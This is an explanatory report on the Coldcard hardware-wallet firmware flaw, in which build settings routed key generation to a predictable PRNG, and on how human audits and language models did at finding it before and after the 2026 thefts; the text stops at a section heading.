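# Can language models find subtle firmware bugs that human audits and static review missed?

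## Firmware, integration defects and the ways code is reviewed

Firmware is software, stored in a device, that directly controls the device's hardware. It starts the processor, runs the screen and the radio, and in a security device creates and protects secret keys. Engineers have long looked for defects in firmware by reading the code, testing it and checking it with software tools. More recently, they have also used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read the source code and comment on it.

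Trezor's *Lessons from the Coldcard incident* describes a fault in a rival maker's bitcoin wallet that went unnoticed from 2021 to 2026. The device contained a working hardware random-number generator, but it drew its secret keys from a software formula whose output a stranger could recompute. The source code was public, and experts had read it, some of them paid to do so. Could a language model have noticed the fault?

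The generator and the formula both work correctly, but the key-making code reaches the wrong one. This is an integration defect, a fault in how separately correct components are connected, configured or built together. Such defects can arise when source code is turned into firmware.

### From source code to firmware

Most firmware is written in C. A compiler turns the source files into machine instructions in up to four stages. GCC, a free compiler common in embedded work, always runs them in this order: preprocessing, compilation proper, assembly and linking.

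The preprocessor edits source code before it is compiled. It replaces macros, which are names that stand for a value or a snippet of code, and keeps or deletes passages according to conditions. According to the GCC manual, `#ifdef` and its opposite `#ifndef` test only whether a macro is defined, while `#if` tests its value. A macro defined as 0 therefore satisfies `#ifdef` but not `#if`. Macros of this kind make up much of the build configuration, the settings that decide which source code goes into the shipped program. Twenty independent on/off settings allow about a million different programs from the same files, so a reader can't tell which program is in the device without knowing the settings.

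Compilation and assembly then turn each source file separately into an object file of machine code. If a function in one file calls a function in another, the compiler leaves the called function's name as a placeholder. The linker then determines which function that name refers to in the finished program, a step called symbol resolution. According to *Resolving Symbols*, a page from the chip maker Microchip's linker manual, the linker ordinarily matches every outside reference to a definition and reports an error if it finds two definitions or none. If it finds exactly one, it reports no error, whatever the function does.

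Much firmware code comes from third parties. Developers often include it as a submodule, which the manual for Git, the standard version-control program, defines as a repository embedded in another, with its own history. The outer repository records only which version of the inner one it uses, so a change inside a library can appear in the device maker's history as a single changed identifier. Someone who downloads the outer repository without its submodules gets empty folders in place of the libraries.

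Here is a toy product with one settings file and two source files.

```c
/* settings.h, written by the device maker */
#define USE_CHIP_RNG 0   /* off: our own driver is board_random() */

/* platform.c, from the software platform */
#if USE_CHIP_RNG
uint32_t get_random(void) { return read_noise_circuit(); }
#else
uint32_t get_random(void) { return next_in_formula(); }
#endif

/* keys.c, from a cryptography library */
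uint32_t make_key(void) { return get_random(); }
```

Each file is sound on its own. The maker has a good driver and switches off the spare. The platform supplies `get_random()` on every chip, using a formula on chips that have no noise circuit. The library takes its key from the platform, which on most boards uses the circuit. When the three are built together, the device's keys come from the formula, and `make_key()` never calls the maker's driver, even though that driver works. The preprocessor deletes the line that uses the circuit, the compiler reports no errors in either source file, and the linker connects the only `get_random()` it finds.

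In `keys.c`, a guard that uses `#if !USE_CHIP_RNG` would stop the build whether the setting is 0 or missing, because `#if` treats an undefined name as zero, according to GCC's *The C Preprocessor*. A careful library author might use `#ifndef USE_CHIP_RNG` instead, but that guard would not stop this build, because the name is defined as 0. The compiler's optional warning about undefined names in `#if` would not appear either, for the same reason.

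The toy example uses an ordinary pattern. MicroPython, a platform for running Python on small chips, has a file called *rng.c* that defines two versions of one function under the same name, one using hardware and the other a formula. The formula version exists because, according to a comment in the file, chips without a noise circuit still need the function, for networking code among other things.

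### Random numbers and entropy

A hardware random-number generator (hardware RNG) is a circuit that produces unpredictable bits from physical noise. In STM32 chips, the noise comes from several ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates whose timing fluctuates slightly, and the circuit combines their outputs into 32-bit numbers (STMicroelectronics, *Introduction to random number generation validation using the NIST statistical test suite*, 2025). A pseudorandom generator (PRNG) is a formula whose output looks random, but anyone who knows its starting state, or seed, can reproduce that output. PRNGs have legitimate uses in cryptography, provided that the seed is secret and comes from an unpredictable source.

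*Recommendation for RBG Constructions* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, uses dice to illustrate the difference. Seeing the current roll doesn't help a player predict the next one, but someone who learns the internal state of a deterministic generator can predict all its output until it receives fresh randomness.

Entropy measures the unpredictability of a value, in bits, and n bits means about 2^n equally likely possibilities. Where the possibilities are not equally likely, NIST uses the worst case: a value has m bits of entropy if the best possible guess is right with a probability of at most 2^−m. In a slide deck for the same series of standards, Kelsey (2016), in *SP 800-90B Overview*, writes this as a formula, where p_max is the probability of the likeliest value:

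h = −log₂(p_max)

If a device seeds its PRNG from a timer with 80,000 equally likely readings, and an attacker knows everything else that goes into the seed, p_max is 1/80,000 and h is about 16.3 bits. The 80,000 figure comes from *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware*, an analysis by the payments company Block. An attacker who tests a million candidates a second would try them all in less than a tenth of a second, but would need about 10^25 years for a key with 128 bits of entropy. If the device starts up so regularly that one reading occurs in 1% of starts, h drops to log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits.

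A longer key doesn't change this. Even if the device stretches its timer reading to 256 bits and scrambles the result with a hash function, there are still only 80,000 possible keys, because a hash function always gives the same output for the same input.

The weakness doesn't show in the output either. STMicroelectronics describes a standard battery of 15 statistical tests for random numbers, which check for problems such as too many ones, long runs and repeated patterns. Kelsey warns that no set of general-purpose tests can measure the entropy of an arbitrary sequence. Such tests can even make the wrong source look better. NIST notes that raw physical noise usually has small detectable flaws, such as slightly biased bits, while a well-designed deterministic generator has none. Entropy is a property of the process that produced a number, so a reviewer has to trace that process.

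### Ways of reviewing code

In a human audit, specialists read the code, usually for a fixed number of days and within an agreed scope. They can ask the developers what a component is for, and can object to a design that breaks no written rule. Trezor argues that these audits work through catalogues of known flaw types and so miss flaws unlike any in the catalogue, and that an audit covers only the code as it was when examined, not later changes. Trezor sells a competing wallet and promotes its own practices in the same post, but neither point depends on that. An auditor whose scope was `keys.c` would miss the toy defect, because the one line they would find there is correct.

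Static analysis means examining code without running it, whether by a person, a conventional tool or a model. Conventional tools check code against rules that flag, for example, a call to a function with a known weakness, or a number from the network that sets the size of a memory copy without a limit check. They are practical to run on every change, but someone has to write the rules. A rule against using the C library's old `rand()` in key-making code would miss a call to `get_random()`. A rule that calls from `make_key()` must end in `read_noise_circuit()` or `board_random()` would catch the defect immediately, but only someone who already doubts the connection is likely to write it.

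Dynamic testing means running the program and observing what it does. Its best-known automated form is fuzzing, which feeds the program enormous numbers of malformed or random inputs and looks for crashes, hangs and memory errors. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey led from NIST, that fuzzers and conventional analysers both produce long lists of candidates, many of them wrong, which human experts still have to sort. Fuzzing would find nothing in the toy product, which never crashes. A more targeted dynamic test, which holds the timer at one value, starts the device twice and compares the keys, would succeed. That test requires the device or a faithful simulation of it, and again a tester who thinks it worth running.

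A language model can also review code just by reading it. Given source files, it lists suspected defects and its reasons for suspecting them. It needs no rule for each type of flaw, and it can use the comments and names that a conventional tool skips. In the toy, the comment beside the setting is a clue that the maker meant keys to come from `board_random()`. But the model sees only the files it is given, so without `settings.h` it has to guess which branch the compiler keeps. Its answers also vary between runs.

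A model agent runs inside a harness, software that gives it files, tools, instructions and repeated attempts. It can open files as it needs them, build the firmware and run parts of it, which is a large practical advantage for finding integration defects. An agent can stop GCC after an intermediate stage to see which lines remain, or list the functions in the finished program to find out which `get_random()` is there, while a model that only reads the code has to infer the answer. However, tools do not guarantee sound reports. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that were asked outright to point out vulnerabilities in small real-world firmware images and produced guesses that were hard to confirm and often spurious. They did better when they first identified the open-source projects inside the image, looked for flaws in that source code, and then had to validate each suspicion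 against the firmware.

### What "a model can find it" may mean

The claim that a model can find a certain bug may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model can recognise the bug when given a hint. If someone gives it the toy's three files and asks whether the key is really random, a correct answer shows that it understands the defect. This is a directed search, in which the reviewer is told the location, the symptom or the kind of bug. Such a demonstration is easy to set up once a defect is public, but it leaves out most of the work, because real firmware has thousands of files and nobody knows in advance which three to read together.

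A stronger claim is that the model can find the bug in open search, without being told that a bug exists or where it is. Lbath and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "discover", which allows no pointer to a candidate, and "validate", which begins with one. For software in general, the survey finds that by November 2026 agents had discovered real vulnerabilities without human intervention and with about an expert's accuracy. Some of these agents were built on models that anyone can download. One success proves that a model can find a particular bug, but a firmware maker can't tell from it how many attempts came before.

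Someone about to ship a product needs to know whether the model finds such bugs reliably enough to depend on. The measure for this is the detection rate, the share of runs in which a reviewer reports a given real defect. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical runs of a model-based scanner over Pillow, an image-processing library. Together, the runs reported four of five known flaws, but a typical run reported only one. This gap is unsurprising, because a flaw with a detection rate of 20% has an 89% chance of turning up at least once in ten independent runs, though repetition doesn't help with a flaw whose detection rate is zero.

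Other studies also found that results vary between runs, though they differ on how much. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran each test three times, found no model consistent throughout, and likened several to a coin flip. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a conventional analyser, ran each scan five times. Of the 158 findings on which a model matched that analyser at least once, 134 appeared in all five scans, but this count excludes the analyser's findings that the models never matched. Half of the models' 161 additional reports appeared in only one scan.

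Some of those extra reports may be real defects that the analyser missed, and others will be false positives, meaning reports of defects that don't exist. A detection rate means little without the number of false positives, since a reviewer that flagged every line would detect every defect. Lbath and colleagues give confirmed shares ranging from about 5% of the reports that the curl project received in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, which makes encryption software for embedded devices.

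The accuracy of a model's reported findings does not measure how many flaws it misses. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but nobody can work out from that figure how many flaws it missed in the same code. Lbath and colleagues graded systems on accuracy because every delivered result can be checked, while the vulnerabilities missed in real software are unknown.

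How much a firmware maker can trust a clean report depends on how often the reviewer misses defects. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a product contains a defect like the toy one. If the reviewer's detection rate for it is 20%, a single run that doesn't report it lowers the chance only to about 8%. If the detection rate is 95%, such a run lowers the chance to roughly 0.5%.

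## The Coldcard defect, traced from source code to device

The Coldcard defect works like the toy one but is spread over more files. The Coldcard is a small device from the Canadian company Coinkite that keeps the keys to its owner's bitcoin offline. During set-up it generates a wallet seed, a large random number from which it derives the wallet's private keys. The owner writes this number down as a list of words, and a 12-word list encodes 128 bits. Anyone who can reproduce the wallet seed can spend the bitcoin. The wallet seed is made from a PRNG's output and is distinct from the PRNG's own seed.

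Coldcard's repository contains the Python code that runs the wallet and the C code that drives the circuit board. It also includes MicroPython, as a submodule, and libngu, a bitcoin cryptography library. According to Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026), the company added libngu in 2021 to get the elliptic-curve code used by Bitcoin Core, the main bitcoin software. The move to libngu also changed where wallet seeds came from.

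### The path of the call

Here are the old and new ways of drawing the random bytes for a wallet seed, with explanatory comments added.

```python
# up to version 3.2.2
seed = bytearray(32)
rng_bytes(seed)           # ckcc.rng_bytes: Coldcard's hardware driver

# from version 4
seed = random.bytes(32)   # ngu.random.bytes: libngu
```

Both request 32 random bytes, and nothing in the new line suggests a weaker source. Block dates the change to a commit of 1 March 2021. According to hodlonaut's *The Paranoid Wallet* (2026), a critical history of the incident, that commit touched 120 files. The firmware used the hardware source in seven places, and the commit switched only two of them to the new source: the wallet seed and the shared random module that feeds it. The other five kept using the hardware source, so its driver was still present and working.

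Block names 4.0.0 as the first affected version. Owners first received the change in 4.0.1, because Coinkite used 4.0.0 only internally, according to Coinkite's *Security Disclosure History* (2026).

`ngu.random.bytes()` calls into C. The lines below, with the last two function bodies shortened, determine where the call ends.

```c
/* libngu: random.c */
extern uint32_t rng_get(void);
#define CHIP_TRNG_32() rng_get()

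#ifndef MICROPY_HW_ENABLE_RNG
#error "get a HW TRNG plz"
#endif

/* Coldcard: mpconfigboard.h */
// We have our own version of this code.
#define MICROPY_HW_ENABLE_RNG (0)

/* MicroPython: ports/stm32/rng.c */
#if MICROPY_HW_ENABLE_RNG
uint32_t rng_get(void) { /* read the noise circuit */ }
#else
uint32_t rng_get(void) { return pyb_rng_yasmarang(); }
#endif
```

libngu obtains its random numbers, 32 bits at a time, through `CHIP_TRNG_32()`. (TRNG stands for true random-number generator, another name for a hardware RNG.) This is a macro for `rng_get()`, and the word `extern` means that some other file supplies that function. MicroPython supplies it. Because the setting is 0, the preprocessor deletes the version that reads the circuit and keeps the one that calls Yasmarang, a small PRNG not designed for cryptography. Yasmarang takes its starting state from the chip's identifier and a few timer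 readings. It reads them once, on the first call, and every later number follows from them.

The setting meant something different in each of the three repositories. In MicroPython, 0 selects the software generator. libngu's guard checks only whether the setting is defined, so even 0 counts as having a hardware generator. Coinkite says its developer believed that the device, having its own driver, needed neither of MicroPython's generators, and so chose 0.

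Coldcard had some reason to prefer its own driver. In a later copy of MicroPython's file, the hardware version returns zero if the circuit doesn't answer within 10 milliseconds, whereas Coldcard's driver fails on a timeout or a repeated sample, according to Block.

In *When random.bytes() runs but doesn't work*, the bitcoin developer ddustin suggests a less deliberate origin for the 0. Coldcard's driver and MicroPython's file both defined the same object, which would have stopped the build with a duplicate-definition error. MicroPython defines that object only in its hardware branch, so setting the value to 0 would have removed the error. The code fits this account, but the commit message is only the word "runs", and the motive is ddustin's guess.

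### Why the build reported no error

The guard in libngu was there to stop exactly this kind of build, but it used `#ifndef`, which lets a setting of 0 through, as in the toy example. This version would have worked:

```c
#if !MICROPY_HW_ENABLE_RNG
#error "get a HW TRNG plz"
#endif
```

The two guards differ in only one case, and Coldcard's setting was that case.

| Setting | Guard with `#ifndef` | Guard with `#if !` | MicroPython's `rng_get()` |
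|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | Stops the build | Stops the build | Software |
| 0 | Lets the build continue | Stops the build | Software |
| 1 | Lets the build continue | Lets the build continue | Hardware |

This was probably a slip. Alekos Filini, who first documented the migration from the commit history, told hodlonaut that the same developer had written a correct guard in Coldcard's own code.

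Even the corrected guard checks only the setting that controls MicroPython's driver, not which function the wallet will call. A maker may reasonably switch that driver off and supply a good `rng_get()` of its own, and the guard would reject that build too. Still, it would have forced someone to look at the problem in March 2021.

The linker selects the definition of `rng_get()` that libngu uses. According to Block, the board's driver exports `random32()` and `random_buffer()` but no global `rng_get()`. The linker therefore found only MicroPython's definition and had no conflict to report.

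Coinkite gives a different explanation for why the build didn't flag the problem. It says the two implementations had the same function signature (the same input and output types), so the build finished without identifying the wrong one. A shared signature explains why the compiler accepted the call, but not why the linker chose that implementation, because a C linker matches names and doesn't compare signatures. If the board's driver had also exported an `rng_get()`, the linker would usually have reported a duplicate definition. The two versions in MicroPython's file do share a name and signature, but the preprocessor removes one before the linker runs.

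Block's account fits the evidence better, and Coinkite's fix supports it, since the repaired build requires the board's driver to define `rng_get()`. This matters in a review because someone who searches the compiled code for two competing functions will find only one. The clue is that a function is missing from the board's driver.

### Why the later safeguards passed

libngu compares each number from `rng_get()` with the one before and rejects a repeat. This is a reasonable test for a noise circuit that has stuck at one value. Two neighbouring 32-bit numbers from a perfect source would match only about once in 4.3 billion pairs, and a PRNG rarely repeats itself either, so Yasmarang passes.

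Next, libngu XORs each number with the output of a second Yasmarang generator, flipping the number's bits wherever the output has a 1. Engineers use XOR this way because the result is unpredictable if either input is, provided that the two are independent. In the Coldcard, however, the second generator starts from constants in libngu's public source code. On the older models, it produces the same sequence on every device, so it adds no entropy.

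The Python code then applies a test of its own and a hash function. This is the current version, as Block gives it:

```python
seed = ngu.random.bytes(32)
assert len(set(seed)) > 4
return ngu.hash.sha256d(seed)
```

The assertion requires more than four different values among the 32 bytes. It would catch a generator that returned only zeros, but almost any working PRNG would pass. The last line applies the hash function SHA-256 twice, which makes the result look uniformly random. The word list that the owner writes down also includes a checksum, but the device calculates it from the wallet seed, so it adds no unpredictability.

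The XOR with fixed constants, the hashing and the checksum are deterministic, so they can't increase the number of possible wallet seeds. The repeat check and the assertion detect only crude faults, which the output didn't have.

### How much entropy was left

Coinkite aimed for 128 bits. Block calculated upper limits on what the devices provided, assuming that an attacker knows the chip's identifier and which random numbers the device has already drawn.

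| Firmware that made the wallet seed | Attacker doesn't know the timer readings | Attacker knows them |
|---|---|---|
| Mk2 and Mk3, affected 4.x versions | Below 40.7 bits | 0 bits |
| Mk4, Mk5 and Q, before the fix | Below 73.3 bits | At most 32 bits |

For the older models, 2^40.7 is the number of possible combinations of timer readings, about 1.8 trillion. 2^128 is about 2 × 10^26 times larger.

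The later models contain two secure elements, chips that store secrets and resist tampering. From March 2022, the firmware used them to add randomness to libngu's generator at start-up:

```python
n = ngu.hash.sha256d(a + b)        # 40 bytes from the two chips
n, = ustruct.unpack('I', n[0:4])   # keeps 4 bytes of the hash
ngu.random.reseed(n)
```

The first line hashes 40 bytes into 32 bytes. The second keeps four of those bytes (32 bits), and the third uses them to replace one part of the generator's state. The rest of the state is unchanged, and MicroPython's generator receives nothing. According to Block, the 40 bytes contain less randomness than their length suggests, because eight of them come from a stored page in one chip and not from a live request for random data. This hardly affects the total, since at most 32 bits can reach the generator.

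The limit for the later models is therefore 73.3 bits, made up of 41.3 from the timers, which have slightly more possible readings on these devices, and 32 from the reseed. Coinkite describes the secure elements' contribution as "a backup to a backup". A 32-bit supplement would have been harmless alongside a working hardware generator, but here it was the only part of the wallet seed that came from a source intended to be random.

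Block calls the figures loose upper limits because they count every combination of timer readings as possible and treat the timers as independent. But the timers all depend on when the device started and how long it has been running, so one reading provides information about the others. Some may hardly vary. On the Mk2 and Mk3, the source code suggests that the clock registers don't advance after a normal cold start, which would lower the limit from 40.7 bits to the 16.3 bits of a single timer. An attacker may also be able to observe or reconstruct the readings. Block hadn't measured any of this on real devices when it published, and it didn't claim to have timed a complete attack.

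Coinkite estimated about 40 bits for the older models and 72 for the later ones, based on its assumptions about the attack at the time. These estimates are close to Block's ceilings, but if Block is right about the timers, the real figures are lower, perhaps much lower.

Block also found a path on the later models that could skip the reseed. The program would catch a certain kind of error early in start-up and continue, leaving libngu's generator in its publicly known starting state. Ordinary failures of the secure elements seem to halt the device before that point, so Block treats this case as unproven.

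### The thefts

The thefts became public on 30 July 2026. In the first wave, thieves moved 1,082.65 bitcoin, then worth about $70.2 million, from 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes, according to *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft* (2026), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer-security response team. The thieves did not need physical access to the devices, because they could regenerate the private keys on their own computers.

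Later totals differ. On 3 August, Fortune (2026) reported about 1,816 bitcoin, worth nearly $116 million, from more than 5,200 addresses. At about the same time, *A Coldcard firmware flaw let hackers drain $70 million in Bitcoin* (Jacobs, 2026) reported 1,367.05 bitcoin from 4,585 addresses. Both took their numbers from the analysis firm Galaxy Research, which described the lower one as preliminary. hodlonaut reports that by 4 August Galaxy had confirmed 1,596 bitcoin from roughly 7,300 addresses and thought suspected cases would bring the total close to 2,000. BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin Hack bei Coldcard* (2026), an article on the company's postmortem from late in the year, gives 1,778.84 bitcoin, or about $114 million.

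Some of the spread probably comes from including or excluding suspected cases. A more basic limitation of all the counts is that the blockchain records addresses and amounts, but not which device made a key, so Galaxy had to infer the link to Coldcards from the pattern of transfers. One owner may also have many addresses, so counting addresses doesn't give the number of people affected. Coinkite's *Current Security Status* says that the public record contains no complete breakdown of victims by model.

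Besides wallet seeds, the firmware used the weak random numbers for paper wallets' private keys, generated passwords and some of the temporary keys that protect data in transit between devices, according to Block. Features that still called `ckcc.rng_bytes()` were unaffected.

Coinkite says that owners who had mixed in at least 50 private dice rolls were safe from this fault. The arithmetic supports this, because 50 rolls of a fair die supply 50 × log₂(6), or about 129 bits of entropy, however weak the device's own contribution. Most other owners of affected wallets had to create a new seed and move their money, because a firmware update can't change an existing seed. Coinkite says that a strong passphrase reduces the immediate risk, but it advises owners who use one to move their money as well.

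### The first fix

Coinkite released corrected firmware for every affected model on 31 July 2026. The new build leaves out MicroPython's fallback file. It also checks symbols (the names each compiled file makes available to the linker) and stops unless the board's own file defines a global `rng_get()` and the fallback file defines no symbols.

This check is a better safeguard than a corrected `#if` because it tests which code supplies the function, without relying on anyone's understanding of a setting. It would also catch the same mistake if a later change to either submodule reintroduced it. The check is easy to run, since standard development tools can list the symbols in a compiled file.

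The release repaired the connection but left other weaknesses in the random-number code. About three weeks later, Coinkite (2026) addressed several of them in an update that replaced Yasmarang with a cryptographic PRNG based on SHA-256 and reseeded it with a full 256 bits from the secure elements. The update also made the firmware check at each startup that `rng_get()` enters the code that reads the hardware. Coinkite notes that this check does not test the quality of the numbers.

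Sending all requests to the circuit had also exposed a new problem. An outside developer reported that a temporary fault in the circuit could leave the generator unavailable until the next restart. The August firmware retries a limited number of times, then stops the device if the fault persists.

### What a reviewer had to put together

Each fact below is simple on its own, and the right-hand column gives a reasonable assumption for someone who hadn't come across it.

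| Fact | Where it lay | Likely assumption without it |
|---|---|---|
| New wallets take their 32 bytes from `random.bytes()` | Coldcard's Python code, `make_new_wallet()` | They still use `ckcc.rng_bytes()` |
| That call leads to `ngu.random.bytes()` | Coldcard, `shared/random.py` | It leads to the board's driver |
| libngu takes its numbers from an outside function, `rng_get()` | libngu submodule, `random.c` | libngu reads the circuit itself |
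| The guard tests only whether the setting exists | libngu submodule, `random.c` | A finished build proves that the hardware RNG is on |
| The setting is 0 | Coldcard, `mpconfigboard.h` for each board | The setting is on |
| At 0, MicroPython still supplies an `rng_get()`, using a PRNG | MicroPython submodule, `ports/stm32/rng.c` | At 0, there is no such function |
| The board's driver exports no `rng_get()` | Coldcard's C driver for the board | libngu reaches the board's driver |
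| The PRNG starts from the chip's identifier and timers | MicroPython submodule, `ports/stm32/rng.c` | It starts from a secret random value |

To judge the later models, a reviewer also had to know about the four-byte truncation in Coldcard's start-up code and the `reseed()` function in libngu, which replaces only one part of the state.

The rows on the route to `rng_get()`, the value of the setting and MicroPython's two branches are enough to prove the defect to someone who knows that the build succeeds, because a second `rng_get()` in the board's driver would normally have made the build fail. The faulty guard is not part of that proof, but it matters because a reader who trusted its error message would have had a good reason to stop looking.

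Coinkite's *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation* places the bug at a boundary between two unrelated submodules and outside the parent code. This is only partly right. The guard and the fallback are in submodules, but the call, the setting and the driver without an `rng_get()` are in Coldcard's own repository. A review of that repository alone would cover half of the table, and a review of either submodule alone would cover a quarter.

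Coinkite's installation instructions tell developers to download the repository together with its submodules. A reviewer who left out the submodules would not have had the source code for either the guard or the PRNG.

A reviewer who built the firmware could have traced `rng_get()` faster with the linker's map file, which records the compiled file that supplied each function. The map would have shown that `rng_get()` came from MicroPython, leaving only the two branches of one source file to check.

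## What people and models reported about the Coldcard firmware

Reviewers had more than five years to make that check. Coinkite published an 18-page postmortem on its blog, dated November 23, 2026. According to CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026), it documents at least 15 independent reviews between 2021 and 2026 that missed the defect. Yet within days of the thefts, several people said they had found the bug in minutes with a language model. Coinkite then reported that three leading models had missed it. Hardly any of these reports gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

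### Reviews before the thefts

The fifteen misses came from reviews with different aims. These reviews include two paid audits, an AI-assisted review that produced 85 findings, and hardware research by Donjon, the security laboratory of the rival wallet maker Ledger.

Donjon's researchers used a laser to disturb one of the two secure elements in the Mk4. Coinkite replied that the attack did not extract the wallet seed, because the Mk4 keeps the seed in the other secure element and encrypts it with a key that an attacker can recover only by compromising three chips. This kind of work tests whether a thief who holds the device can extract the seed. The result doesn't depend on how well the seed was generated, so Donjon's work is not evidence about whether experts can spot the defect in seed generation.

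Other reviewers came closer to finding the bug. According to Coinkite's technical account, they confirmed that the finished firmware included the driver for the hardware generator, but did not check which `rng_get()` the wallet seed code used. In the postmortem, as quoted by BTC-ECHO, Coinkite concedes that each of its own checks tested something related to the problem but not the problem itself. Other features were using the driver, which would reassure most people.

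An outside reviewer who goes by Shiny reports on Coinkite's status page that a Mk4 with the repaired firmware, version 5.6.0, read the hardware random number generator eight times while drawing the 32 bytes for a seed. That is the correct count, because each read supplies four bytes. The same test would have exposed the bug in the old firmware by showing zero reads, even if the tester didn't understand the macros in the code.

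The value of the paid audits as evidence depends on what they covered. Coinkite says most internal and third-party reviews concentrate on cryptographic and bitcoin-specific logic, which would leave out a fault in the build. Outsiders were also examining the product, since the status page lists 30 security-relevant events and 13 coordinated disclosures in Coldcard's published history.

Proto and Bitkey's newsletter *MONDAY, AUG03* relays one theory, from a post by someone called skot, about why nobody noticed the bug. Proto and Bitkey are businesses within Block, which sells a rival wallet. Coinkite adopted a licence that restricts commercial reuse after another company built a wallet from Coldcard's code. skot argues that the best reviewers of code are people who build it into their own products, and that the licence removed their reason to read closely. The point about incentives is sensible,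 but it is much harder to say whether the licence kept anyone from finding this bug, and the newsletter calls for proper forensic work before anyone accepts that explanation.

### Coinkite's own AI review

On 30 July 2026, Coinkite wrote that it had used one of the best available AI models to review its code a few weeks earlier, and that the model had not found this bug or any other serious problem. In a later statement, Coinkite said it had run AI-assisted reviews on its "critical codebases", including in the weeks before the thefts. Neither statement includes the model's name, the prompt, the files reviewed or the number of runs.

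In its two statements, Coinkite doesn't connect this review with the one that had 85 findings. They could be the same, since a list of 85 minor remarks would fit "nothing serious", but there are hints that they were separate. CoinLab calls the 15 reviews independent and says that one of them used an AI security tool, whereas Coinkite ran its model itself. BTC-ECHO, summarising the same postmortem, mentions AI-assisted reviews in the plural. These reports therefore don't establish that a leading model produced 85 findings and missed the worst fault in the device. The 85 findings are also unrelated to the 85 critical issues that Bitcoin Magazine reported from the Bitcoin Red Team, a campaign that scanned 390 projects after the thefts.

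Coinkite's early run has gaps, but unlike the later tests, it was a real open search because nobody at the company knew of the bug. The result is embarrassing for Coinkite but also convenient, since missing the bug looks more excusable if the best AI can't find it either.

### The diagnosis after the thefts

It took about a day to find the cause after bitcoin began to move. WuBlockchain, in *Coldcard's Five-Year Vulnerability*, puts the start of the first wave of transfers at 01:10 UTC on 30 July, the evening of 29 July in North America. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, says users discovered the losses on 30 July and the bug was identified the same day. Block also published its analysis that day.

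The cause was not clear from the thefts alone. According to WuBlockchain, Coinkite's chief executive, Rodolfo Novak, first suggested that the victims had imported seeds that were already weak or compromised. The security researcher Jameson Lopp noticed that some owners had lost only part of their holdings, which might have meant that the thief had individual private keys rather than whole seeds.

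But the thefts greatly narrowed the search, giving an engineer who started that morning a product, a symptom, a likely part of the code and a rough date. Wallets that their owners said had never been connected to the internet were being emptied in bulk, which is hard to explain unless someone could calculate the keys. At least one apparent victim named the Coldcard. The stolen coins dated from between 2021 and 2026, according to Protos' *Coldcard attack*, so changes made in 2021 were worth checking.

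This was therefore a directed search. The engineer could open the function that creates a wallet, find the line that requests random bytes and trace that call to its end. Rob Hamilton, who runs the bitcoin custody and insurance firm AnchorWatch, described the same approach on Bitcoin Optech's podcast *Newsletter #416 Recap* (2026). He said that as soon as the reports looked credible, security engineers pointed the latest AI models at the random-number code that the device used to create keys.

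Establishing which models were affected took longer than finding the cause. Coinkite at first believed that the Mk4, Mk5 and Q were unaffected. Protos reports that Gregory Sanders, a Bitcoin Core developer who had confirmed the flaw on the older models, was also inclined to think so but changed his mind about an hour later. Judging the later models meant following a second path through the code, the one from the secure elements, and a reviewer who has just found a satisfying explanation can easily stop before doing that.

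Block's quick diagnosis shows that skilled engineers can trace the problem once they have a reason to look, but not how likely the same engineers were to start looking in June.

### Models that found the bug and models that missed it

Hamilton's results, which he called anecdotal, varied greatly between models. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, found the problem on the first attempt. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, might find it with a carefully worded prompt. Anthropic's service moved him from its Fable model to Opus and was little help. He was impressed enough to urge every maintainer of bitcoin software to start scanning. His praise may not be impartial, because his group had accounts from Kimi's makers, according to a colleague's message he read out on the podcast.

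In the most quoted success, described by WuBlockchain, a Reddit user reported giving the Coldcard code to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an instruction like "check for vulnerabilities". The user said it identified the random-number path as the problem after about eight minutes. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, reportedly did the same in about 20 minutes without internet access. WuBlockchain notes that the user did not fully disclose the commit, the exact model versions, the system prompts, the logs or any proof that GLM-5.2 was offline. When WuBlockchain wrote its account in early August, nobody had independently reproduced either result.

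Protos reports that the developer Stephen DeLorme also succeeded. He said Claude Opus 5 found the flaw after he cloned the firmware's repository.

Another team ran Opus and missed the bug. According to Proto and Bitkey, citing a post on X, the team explained that it had not downloaded all of Coldcard's submodules, so some of the files involved in the defect were missing. The remaining code included comments stating that the hardware would provide high-quality random bytes, and a model that read only those files would have found nothing wrong.

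Coinkite said in August that it had run models including Kimi K3, Claude Fable and Codex 5.6 on its code since the incident, and that none of them found the bug. It again gave no prompts, files or run counts.

The table organizes these reports. It omits the number of runs because that number wasn't reported for any of the model tests.

| Review | Model | Instructions and code | Prior knowledge | Result | Weight as evidence |
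|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donjon's hardware work | None | Laser attack on a secure element | None | Outside its aim | None |
| Two paid audits | None | Depends on the agreed scope | None | Missed | Slight without the scope |
| AI-assisted review with 85 findings | Unclear | Unclear | None | Missed | Slight |
| Coinkite, weeks before the thefts | "One of the best available" | Critical codebases, prompt unknown | None | Missed | Moderate, as a real open search |
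| Block, 30 July | Unclear | Path from wallet creation to the generator | Thefts | Found | Strong, but only for directed search |
| Hamilton | Kimi K3 | Pointed at the random-number code | Thefts | Found | Slight, and only for directed search |
| Hamilton | Codex | The same, with careful prompting | Thefts | Sometimes found | Slight |
| Reddit user | Claude Code, version unknown | General request, commit unknown | Bug already public | Found in about 8 minutes | Slight |
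| Reddit user | GLM-5.2, reportedly offline | Commit unknown | Bug already public | Found in about 20 minutes | Slight |
| DeLorme | Claude Opus 5 | Cloned repository, prompt unknown | Bug already public | Found | Slight |
| Team on X | Claude Opus | Some submodules absent | Unclear | Missed | Moderate, on the importance of files |
| Coinkite, after the thefts | Kimi K3, Claude Fable, Codex 5.6 | Unknown | Bug known to Coinkite | Missed | Slight |

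### How both sets of reports can be true

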